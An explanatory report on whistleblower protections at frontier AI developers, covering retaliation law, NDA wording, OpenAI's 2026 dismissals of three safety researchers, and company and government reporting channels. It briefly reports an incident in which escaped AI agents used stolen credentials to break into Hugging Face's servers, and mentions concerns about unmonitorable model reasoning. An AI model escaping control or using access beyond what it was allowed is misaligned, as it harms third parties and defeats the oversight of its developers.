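A lawyer for the whistleblowers said the SEC had responded to their complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The complaint cannot have caused OpenAI's retreat in May. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the retreat to media coverage and say the law gave Kokotajlo "scant protection".

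### SEC Rule 21F-17

The whistleblowers relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act. It forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, a company can violate the rule by imposing a silencing agreement, even if nobody stays quiet because of it. The rule thus addresses the main weakness of only declaring such clauses unenforceable, because the company risks a penalty for writing one.

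Correcting the contract afterwards does not necessarily prevent a penalty. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to change the contract's wording and contact employees who had signed.

According to GAO, the SEC brought 32 actions over attempts to impede whistleblower reports between the start of its whistleblower programme in 2011 and November 2024. It brought 11 of them in fiscal year 2024, more than in any earlier year. The largest penalty was $18 million, against J.P. Morgan's brokerage business over secrecy terms in client agreements. That sum would cover one year's average stock pay for 12 OpenAI employees, so a penalty of that size is unlikely to worry a frontier developer much, though the publicity might.

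The rule applies to both private and listed companies, but it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An employee worried about a dangerous model therefore has to argue that the company misled investors. That is harder at a private company, which makes fewer formal disclosures to investors, so Anthropic's listing should make the rule more useful to its staff.

The SEC's rule does not protect someone who wants to warn the FTC, a state emergency office or a journalist. The FTC has declared that contracts which obstruct its investigations are unenforceable, but GAO lists no action by the FTC against a company for writing one. The SEC also cannot reverse a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues therefore want Congress to include a similar ban in AI law and to expressly list equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation.

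### A clause that protects secrets and permits warnings

Companies have strong reasons to keep some secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and methods by hiring one employee. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research.

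Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a similar point about the 2024 open letter, which asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information after other channels had failed. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduced, he said this commitment would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He added that developers had long tolerated, and even supported, public worry about AI as long as nobody broke confidence. He would have accepted a narrower request to let staff discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

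This is a good argument for NDAs, but it does not justify non-disparagement agreements or threats to vested equity. It is also compatible with confidential reports to the authorities, which federal law already allows in some cases. LawAI explains that since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act does not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law, but a company could allow the same confidential disclosures about those dangers in its own contracts.

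An NDA could list what it really needs to protect, such as weights, source code, training methods, customer data and details that would help an attacker. It could then add a paragraph like this:

> No agreement with the company stops you from reporting a possible violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to a government agency, your lawyer or the company's board. You do not need permission, you do not have to tell the company, and you may keep any reward. You may criticise the company publicly if you do not reveal confidential information. Your vested shares and your right to join share sales do not depend on your silence. You may show this agreement to anyone.

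Some of this wording has precedents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, will not approve a settlement unless it leaves the employee free to report to the government. California requires exit agreements with a non-disparagement clause to state that employees may discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. The model paragraph goes further by covering dangers that are legal and by protecting equity.

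It would not let an employee give secret test results to a newspaper, so it should answer most of Achiam's objection. Staff may still misjudge what counts as a serious danger, but confidential reporting limits the harm from a mistake.

Outsiders know more about what companies have promised than about what their contracts contain. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, and Anthropic limited its use of them in its 2025 safety framework. Either company could let outsiders check whether its contracts match its promises by publishing its standard employment and exit agreements, which should not contain trade secrets.

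## Dismissals and the proof of retaliation

Better contracts mostly help people who are leaving. A company can also discourage insider disclosure by firing someone, because everyone who stays sees what happened. But a dismissal that follows a disclosure is retaliation only if the disclosure helped cause it. If an engineer warns the board about a model on Monday and is fired on Friday, the timing suggests retaliation, but managers may have discovered on Wednesday that the engineer was selling secrets.

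Retaliation is a claim about cause, so a court has to ask what the company would have done if the employee had kept quiet, which nobody can observe. The employer also holds most of the evidence, such as messages between managers and records of how it treated other staff, and few managers write down that they are firing someone for giving a warning.

Employers accused of retaliation can usually give another reason for the dismissal. Sometimes that reason has nothing to do with the disclosure, as when a company cites poor work or harassment. An alleged breach of confidentiality is harder to separate from the disclosure, because the misconduct and the warning may be the same act. Suppose a researcher emails a secret test result to an outside expert because the result looks dangerous. The company says it fired the researcher for breaching confidentiality, and the researcher says it was for giving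 the warning. The case then depends on whether the law protects that disclosure to that recipient. If it does, the company's own explanation is strong evidence of retaliation. If it doesn't, the researcher probably has no claim, however important the warning was.

### Two tests of cause

Several American whistleblower laws use a "contributing factor" test. The employee has to show that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew or suspected this, and that the disclosure played some part in the decision to punish them. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. The employee does not have to prove malice. The US Supreme Court confirmed this for one such law in 2024, in a case brought by a former UBS employee.

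Other laws require the disclosure to be a "but-for" cause of the dismissal, meaning the employee must prove that they would have kept the job if they had not spoken. The disclosure need not be the only cause. The employer only has to offer a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the employee then has to show that this reason does not explain it.

| | Contributing factor | Decisive cause |
|---|---|---|
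| What the employee must prove | The disclosure played some part in the dismissal | Without the disclosure, there would have been no dismissal |
| What the employer must prove | It would have fired the person anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | Nothing, once it has given a lawful reason |
| Who loses if it is unclear whether the employer would have fired the person anyway | The employer | The employee |

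Suppose a researcher reported a danger and also broke a company rule. A judge finds that the report contributed to the dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired the researcher for breaking the rule alone. The researcher loses under the decisive-cause test, because that chance would have to be below 50%, but wins under the contributing-factor test, because 60% does not meet the "clear and convincing" standard. Courts put no exact number on that standard. If it means roughly 75%, the two tests give different results only when the chance is between 50% and 75%.

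The argument for the contributing-factor test is that the employer has the records, so it should lose the case if they are inconclusive. However, an employee who expects to be fired could report a danger to protect themselves, and the company would then need strong proof to dismiss them. This could matter at a frontier developer, where a careless employee might expose a model's weights. But a company that documents the misconduct and applies its rules evenly should be able to meet the standard.

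Timing is often an employee's first evidence of retaliation, but it is weaker evidence for people who work on safety. Raising concerns is part of their job, so almost any dismissal of a safety researcher will come soon after they have raised one. Better evidence would be a colleague who broke the same rule, raised no concerns and kept their job.

### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. By his account, he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI was not protecting its secrets well enough against espionage, especially by China. He says he sent it to the board after a major security incident, and that the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. thezvi, who summarises this account, cautions that it is only one side of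 the story.

The main reason the company gave for firing him was that he had leaked a planning document by sharing it with outside researchers six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that the only line OpenAI could cite as confidential was about planning for human-level AI in 2027–28, which matched the team's public goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that the company dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. OpenAI later told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

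Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him that, without the security memo, he would have been warned instead of fired. If that is accurate, the memo was decisive, and he could meet either test of cause even if he had also leaked something. But OpenAI denies that the memo led to his firing, and he would still have needed a law that protected a memo about espionage sent to the company's own board.

The case of Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, differs because her alleged misconduct did not involve disclosing information. *The Wall Street Journal* reported, as summarised in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, that OpenAI fired her in early January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation.

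Tech Brew stresses that the dismissal came right after these objections, but an executive in her position would have objected to things regularly. A court would want to know who made the complaint and when, and how OpenAI treated other people who faced similar accusations. If the complaint was well founded and OpenAI normally fires people for such conduct, the company should win under either test, even if some executives were glad to see her go. If managers had ignored the complaint until she opposed the product, her case would be much stronger.

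### The three dismissals of autumn 2026

The background to OpenAI's best-known dismissals is the Hugging Face incident, which the company revealed in July 2026. Escaped AI agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, both outside safety groups, had six days of access, and that critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little access. METR published a detailed report in late August.

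Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees then popularized the term.

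OpenAI fired all three researchers around the end of September. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October, and OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI defended the dismissals on X the next day.

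### The researchers' account

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that the three acted within the company's working norms and believed they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies "in real time". They also denied leaking material for an article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work because they were trying to get companies to limit such designs.

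Each of them has also spoken about their own case:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He quoted the head of safety as saying the company no longer trusted him. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*.
- **Wang** said OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive within minutes.
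- **Balesni** wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, he had coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has said publicly that a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

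OpenAI gave reporters a little more detail. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of coverage by TechCrunch and CNBC, reports that a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken.

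This vagueness does not show that the accusation is false. Employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals, and describing a leak in detail could reveal the same information again. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks because The Information's article had appeared on 1 September. The company's explanation has changed little since the news broke.

### What is agreed, disputed and undisclosed

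Nobody seems to dispute that OpenAI fired all three and publicly blamed their handling of information, that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. According to the memo, OpenAI also agrees with the letter's main recommendations, which are to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep models monitorable, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety researchers.

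The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke rules that existed at the time. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the policies were still being developed. The two sides also disagree about whether confidential information reached an outsider who was not supposed to have it, and whether the researchers' views on safety influenced the decision to dismiss them.

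OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. The researchers mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo but say OpenAI never raised it with them. Outsiders do not know whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs.

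OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. This detail emerged later in October and appears in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), an article about a letter that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. The Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but members of the minority party cannot compel a company to reply.

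The letter also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin does not identify the two employees, so the exchange is evidence of how OpenAI received one warning, but not of why it fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

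### Whether talking to METR was a disclosure

Both tests of cause apply only if the researchers made a disclosure that the law protects. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, reserved judgement on the dismissals, but said that the law generally protects Californian whistleblowers only when they tell the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

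Korbak's position is more complicated because OpenAI had invited METR in. His best defence against the charge of misconduct is that he was just doing his job. But if he gave METR only what OpenAI wanted it to have, the company was disclosing the information through him, and he was not a whistleblower in any ordinary sense. If he gave METR more than that, he made an insider disclosure but may also have broken the company's rules.

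OpenAI's approval for an evaluator to have access also has limits. OpenAI might have allowed METR to see logs from the Hugging Face incident but not the design of an unreleased model, or approved a shared folder but not a private chat. Greenblatt's organisation had also received official access, but that does not mean OpenAI had approved every conversation with him. Whether the researchers went beyond their permission depends on its exact terms, which may not have existed if OpenAI really was writing the rules during the investigation.

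The researchers might have a stronger claim based on something they said inside the company. Balesni, for example, talked to board members about monitoring models. If he told them about a danger that the law covers, that conversation might count as a protected disclosure even though his exchanges with outsiders did not. A report to the authorities would also fit Bullock's description. In the same week as the dismissals, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. An employee who gave that office the information OpenAI accuses the three of sharing would probably have been in a much better legal position.

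### Applying the two tests

If one of the researchers could identify a protected internal warning, they would still need evidence under the contributing-factor test that the people who fired them knew about the warning and that it affected the decision. A message from an executive complaining about the warning would help a lot, as would notes showing that investigators had asked about the researcher's views on safety, which Aschenbrenner says OpenAI did in his case.

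OpenAI would then have to produce the policy, show that the researcher had broken it, and show that it would have fired someone who broke it but had raised no concerns. In Wang's case, the IT department's records and her message to the executive would matter most. If they supported her account, OpenAI would struggle to show that it normally fires people for such a mistake. If the records showed that she had opened many sensitive emails over several weeks, its case would be much easier to make.

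Under the decisive-cause test, the researcher would have to prove that they would otherwise have kept their job. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated colleagues who did the same thing. If other employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers and received only a reminder of the rules, the company's explanation would look weak. If it had fired every employee it caught doing so, the researcher would probably lose.

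The disappearing messages show why the burden of proof matters. Someone hiding a leak would use them, but so would someone who valued privacy. Once the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether they contained secrets. The missing evidence mainly hurts OpenAI under the contributing-factor test, because the company has to justify the dismissal, but mainly hurts the researchers under the decisive-cause test.

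According to Bot Mutiny, CNBC found that all three dismissed employees had posted on X in September about safety or the need to pace AI development. But hundreds of their colleagues had signed the petition on pacing, so supporting the idea was not enough to get someone fired. OpenAI may still have treated these three more harshly because they were prominent. A court would have to consider each of them separately, since the accusation about Wang's email access is quite different from the one about Korbak and METR.

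### The feared chilling effect

In their letter, the researchers worry mainly about the people who still work at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that were normal until the previous week. Wang wrote more bluntly on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

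This fear could spread even if the dismissals were justified, because employees react to what they think happened. Outsiders would also have less reason to be reassured if no one else complained. But the researchers are not neutral, and they had already left the company when they described its mood. Their letter is evidence that some colleagues were afraid, but not of how many or for how long.

A company would want some of this fear if the three really had leaked secrets, because confidentiality rules are meant to deter leaks. The fear does harm when employees also stop doing things the rules allow, such as answering an evaluator's questions or telling a manager that a test went badly.

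An anonymous survey could measure this directly by asking staff whether they would do each of those things. It would work best if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October, since people may misremember how they felt in September. Researchers could compare the answers with those of staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although those employees also read about the dismissals and may have become more cautious.

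Surveys are less informative when teams are small. Suppose 70% of safety staff would have taken a concern to an outside evaluator before the dismissals, and 60% would do so afterwards. A survey would need about 360 respondents each time to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual level of statistical significance if different people answered, and fewer if the same people answered twice. Even then, a survey of a small safety team could miss the loss of one in seven potential whistleblowers.

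People's behavior may reveal more than their statements. METR would probably notice if staff who used to reply within an hour began to send every question to a lawyer. OpenAI could count internal safety reports, and outsiders could count the papers its researchers co-author with people elsewhere. Petitions offer another rough measure. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 open letter did so anonymously, and a future petition might show whether people had again become reluctant to give their names. All these measures could also change for other reasons. Fewer internal reports, for example, might mean OpenAI had fixed some of its problems.

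OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by stating clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the three researchers asked. It could do this without discussing the researchers themselves. Even a strict rule, such as a ban on private chats with evaluators, would let staff use the approved channels without fear. If staff have to guess what the company allows, cautious ones will tell evaluators less than it permits.

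## Reporting channels inside and outside the company

A reporting channel is an established way for an insider to pass a concern to someone whose job includes receiving it. Every large developer has several, and governments have opened more. Five questions bring out most of the differences between them:

1. **Who may use it?** Some channels exclude contractors and outside evaluators.
2. **Who receives the report?** It may be a safety expert, a lawyer or the person who made the decision in question.
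3. **Can the reporter stay anonymous?** The recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know who sent it. The recipient of a confidential report knows but keeps the name secret.
4. **What can the recipient do?** Some can stop a release or impose a fine, while others can only pass the report on.
5. **Does the reporter hear back?** Someone who gets no answer can't tell an active investigation from a lost email.

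No channel does well on all five. An unsigned letter hides the sender very well, but the recipient can't ask the sender to clarify it. A head of safety could restore a disabled safeguard in an afternoon, but may be the person who disabled it.

### Managers, hotlines, committees and boards

Most concerns should go to a manager first. The manager usually understands the system and may fix the problem the same day, and the reporter can find out what happened by asking. The reporter has no anonymity, though, and a manager under pressure to finish a model may not want to hear about a fault in it.

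A hotline is a phone line or web form, usually run on an outside vendor's software, that lets staff report anonymously. The compliance staff who read the reports often know more about fraud and harassment than about training AI models, so they have to consult a technical colleague.

Safety committees have expertise that hotline staff lack, but employees often have to go through someone else to reach them. Boards, which have the most power, have the least information. In 2023, for example, one of OpenAI's directors learned of an unapproved GPT-4 test from an employee in a hallway. A working channel to the board would have been more reliable.

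Using an internal channel can be risky. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside the company, as had 95% of the people in retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These figures appear in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at frontier developers.

Suppose both figures described the same 100 whistleblowers, 20 of whom faced retaliation. Then 19 of the 75 who first reported inside the company would have faced retaliation (25%), compared with 1 of the 25 who went straight to the SEC (4%). The real gap may be quite different, because the two figures describe different groups of people. Some gap is likely, though, because an employer can't easily punish someone it doesn't know about.

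The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. This advice suits fraud better than AI safety problems. The SEC can recover investors' money years later, but it can't repair a model's safeguards within a week, while an engineer inside the company might.

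### What four companies publish

In late 2025 AI companies still published little about their reporting channels. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked several of them whether they had a public whistleblowing policy. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that OpenAI pointed to its published policy, xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic published part of its policy a month later.

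**OpenAI** has published the fullest policy, the 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct, which includes intentional breaches of AI safety policies, from "AI Safety Concerns", which are good-faith worries that a model or product could cause harm.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. For a safety concern, the Compliance team asks experts whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it, but promises to tell the person who raised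 the concern when the review ends.

There is a reasonable case for not formally investigating every disagreement between safety researchers. They disagree all the time, and investigating each disagreement would waste a lot of time and make colleagues wary of each other. But OpenAI's review mainly checks whether the person who made a decision had the authority to make it, rather than whether they made it well. An engineer who thinks the chief executive was wrong to release a model may learn only that the chief executive was entitled to decide.

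People who report anonymously through OpenAI's Integrity Line can exchange messages with Compliance. In a statement about the policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it introduced the line in April 2024 and that staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. The company's examples of misconduct include media leaks and the unauthorised use of other communication channels, so a colleague could use the line to report a researcher for discussing a danger with an outsider on Signal.

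AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's and finds that it at least partly meets 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI's main remaining objections are that staff can't appeal or go directly to the Safety and Security Committee, and that Compliance may not be independent of executives.

**Anthropic** published a reporting policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through NAVEX software, and research partners and outside evaluators seem to be able to use the channel too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. A complaint that a release broke the scaling policy therefore goes by default to one of the two people who approve releases. The president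 is more independent of the decision, but is also a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its staff comply with the reporting policy through internal and external reviews, which AIWI describes as a first for a frontier developer. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, employees can also use an emergency alert system to report harmful uses of its services and a forum to suggest safety improvements.

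**Google** relies on a general code of conduct, in which it directs staff to a manager, human resources, an ethics team or a helpline. Anyone with a complaint about the chief executive or another very senior executive can also write to the board's Audit Committee, anonymously if they like, but only by post. Contractors and interns can use the helpline. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warns that it can't contact people who use the helpline anonymously, so they have to check back in case it needs more information.

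**Microsoft** offers a particularly wide choice of reporting routes, including any manager in the company, the finance and legal departments, a web portal, a phone line and a fax number (*Speaking up*). Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) encourages employees to use these routes to raise concerns about the framework and how the company carries it out.

In November 2025 Microsoft added a category to its internal reporting portal for concerns about how it develops and deploys technology. The company's president, Brad Smith, announced the change in a memo that GeekWire published. Microsoft had been investigating a report in *The Guardian* that Israeli military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, and had found evidence for parts of the story. Adding a dedicated internal route made sense, since a newspaper had prompted that investigation.

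| | OpenAI | Anthropic (scaling policy only) | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Staff, interns and contractors | Staff and directors, and apparently evaluators | Staff, interns and contractors | Employees |
| Who receives it | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer or president | Manager, ethics team or helpline; Audit Committee for top executives | Manager or a central team |
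| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where local law permits |
| What the recipient can do | Investigate misconduct; refer safety concerns upwards | Influence releases directly | Investigate breaches of the code | Investigate breaches of policy |
| Reply | Deadlines for misconduct only | Messages through the vendor's software | Anonymous reporters must check back | Reporters can check the status online |

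### The internal process that SB 53 requires

California has set minimum standards for internal reporting channels at large frontier developers since January 2026. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR wrote for developers' staff, a company must let a "covered employee" report anonymously if the employee believes in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

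The company must then update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* welcomes the quarterly briefings because they let the board oversee the channel as well as the individual complaints.

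Three months between briefings is a long time at a frontier developer. If a report arrives at a random point in the quarter and the company waits for the next briefing, the directors will hear about it after 45 days on average. Claude Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in less than 45 days. A company can brief its directors sooner, and it should do so when a report is urgent.

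LawAI also points out that the law doesn't define the "reasonable" process it requires. A company could put its own lawyers in charge, or an executive whom an employee might accuse. The law doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only covered employees can use the channel, the company has fewer people to suspect. OpenAI appears to let everyone use its anonymous line, which makes identification harder.

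AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy leaves out several of the law's requirements, including the monthly updates and quarterly briefings. OpenAI may still meet these requirements, which apply regardless of the policy. But a reporter who doesn't know about the monthly update won't know to complain if it doesn't arrive.

Ganz and Koch (Koch founded AIWI) would go further than California. They would make the channel independent of executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control, and ideally let staff report directly to the board. Reporting to the board would have clear advantages for complaints about a chief executive. It would work less well for technical problems unless the board had its own expert staff, since most directors couldn't tell a serious fault in a model's safeguards from a trivial one.

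### Whether staff know about the channels

Even a well-designed reporting channel does not help employees who do not know it exists. In an anonymous survey reported by Wilson and colleagues, some AI employees did not know about reporting channels, and others feared retaliation for using them. One respondent had not known that government channels existed and believed that using them would have broken a confidentiality agreement. Federal law often protects such reports, so this person may have kept quiet because of a misunderstanding.

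Wilson and colleagues quote individual answers but give no percentages, so their evidence shows that this confusion exists but not how common it is. AIWI has designed a survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta that includes questions about awareness. Because respondents are anonymous, AIWI includes questions that only real employees should be able to answer and checks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. People who care about whistleblowing are probably more likely to take part, so the survey may still overstate how much the average employee knows.

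Companies could get better evidence by asking a random sample of their staff how they would report a broken safeguard. They could also publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how many of the people who made them later complain of retaliation. A sudden fall in reports, or a sharp rise in the anonymous share, would be worth investigating.

### Authorities and journalists

Outside channels differ most in what the recipient can do:

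| Channel | Who may use it | Anonymity | What the recipient can do | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Employees with a legal violation to report; covered employees for catastrophic risks | SB 53 gives no guarantee | Sue over violations of SB 53; refer reports to other agencies | SB 53 sets no deadline |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Employees, for violations of law; anyone, for critical safety incidents | SB 53 gives no guarantee | Collect reports, with no clear power to make a company act | SB 53 sets no deadline |
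| EU AI Office | People who work for or with a developer | Yes | Demand information, test models and seek fines | Yes, through a secure inbox |
| Members of Congress | Anyone | By agreement with the office | Ask questions; hold hearings and issue subpoenas if they control a committee | Depends on the office |
| SEC | Anyone | Yes, but a reward requires a lawyer | Investigate and penalise breaches of securities law | Often little |
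| Journalists | Anyone | By agreement with the journalist | Publish | Usually |

California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the agency that seems best placed to review them. Under SB 53, covered employees can also report catastrophic risks to the attorney general even when no law has been broken. LawAI doubts that these reports would lead to much action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation. The Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' own incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't list it as a recipient of employees' warnings about catastrophic risk. An employee who sends a warning there because it seems the most relevant office could therefore lose protection.

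**The European Union.** In November 2025 the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. Insiders can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The tool appears to use the same commercial software as OpenAI's Integrity Line.

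An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, because the act covers models that American companies offer in Europe. Kodama and Chen explain that enforceable protection from retaliation was due to begin in August 2026 for employees whose contracts come under EU law, which would exclude many Californians. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the rules in the same month, including by fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a violation.

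**Congress.** A member of Congress can draw attention to a problem that no agency has authority over. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises members' offices on working with whistleblowers. But LawAI notes that SB 53 protects disclosures to a "federal authority" without defining the term, which may not include members of Congress. OpenAI's own policy does cover disclosures to Congress. Members' power also depends on whether their party holds the majority, and the House Democrats who questioned OpenAI about the dismissals were in the minority.

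The SEC has investigators, subpoena powers and long experience with tips, but its authority is limited to securities law. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes less enforcement and lower whistleblower awards, though regulators still treated AI-related conduct as a priority.

AIWI has documented 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists and 6 in which they gave their names. It found that anonymous reporting had grown much faster over the previous year. These counts can't show whether insiders prefer journalists to regulators, because confidential reports to regulators usually stay secret.

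Expertise affects all of these channels. An agency that can't judge a technical report will probably have to ask the company to explain it, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. Deadlines would help too. Ganz and Koch argue that people stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to happen if they report. They recommend following the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which requires acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months.

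### Organisations that support insiders

Support organisations help an insider decide whether to report, to whom and how. They can't order a company to do anything, but a few hours of advice could prevent a serious mistake, such as copying files the insider doesn't need.

AIWI puts insiders in touch with lawyers, many of whom work for free, and offers grants towards legal defence. It also runs a service called Third Opinion for people who aren't sure they have found a real problem. The insider asks an anonymous question without revealing confidential information, and AIWI and the insider together choose independent experts to answer it. This could filter out some false alarms before they reach a regulator, but a question with all the confidential details removed may be too vague to answer well.

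The Signals Network, a non-profit that works in the United States and Europe, arranges legal advice, psychological support and help with personal security. It has particular experience with people who have spoken to the press. That help matters most after publication, when a source may face lawyers, reporters and online abuse at the same time.

Another organisation, Psst.org, lets technology workers deposit information in an encrypted store and can connect people who have noticed the same problem. Wilson and colleagues, who include a Psst.org staff member, illustrate the benefit with Boeing. Boeing's whistleblowers had each seen separate safety hazards but didn't know about one another, so none of them could show the whole pattern and the company could dismiss them one at a time.

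### One report by two routes

Suppose a large developer states in its public safety framework that an automatic filter stops its model from helping people make biological weapons. While looking into slow responses, an engineer discovers that someone switched the filter off for certain customers three weeks ago. The company's reporting policy resembles OpenAI's.

On Monday the engineer tells a manager inside the company that the filter is off. The manager asks the team in charge of it, which replies that the change is temporary and that the right people know. The report could easily stall here because everyone has been polite and the engineer has received an answer, even though the filter is still off two weeks later.

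The engineer then makes an anonymous report. Compliance has to decide whether it describes misconduct, meaning somebody intentionally broke a safety policy, or a safety concern, meaning a team made a debatable technical decision. The company's deadlines apply to misconduct but not to safety concerns. Compliance will probably ask the filter team, since few other people understand the system, but that team has an interest in calling it a technical decision.

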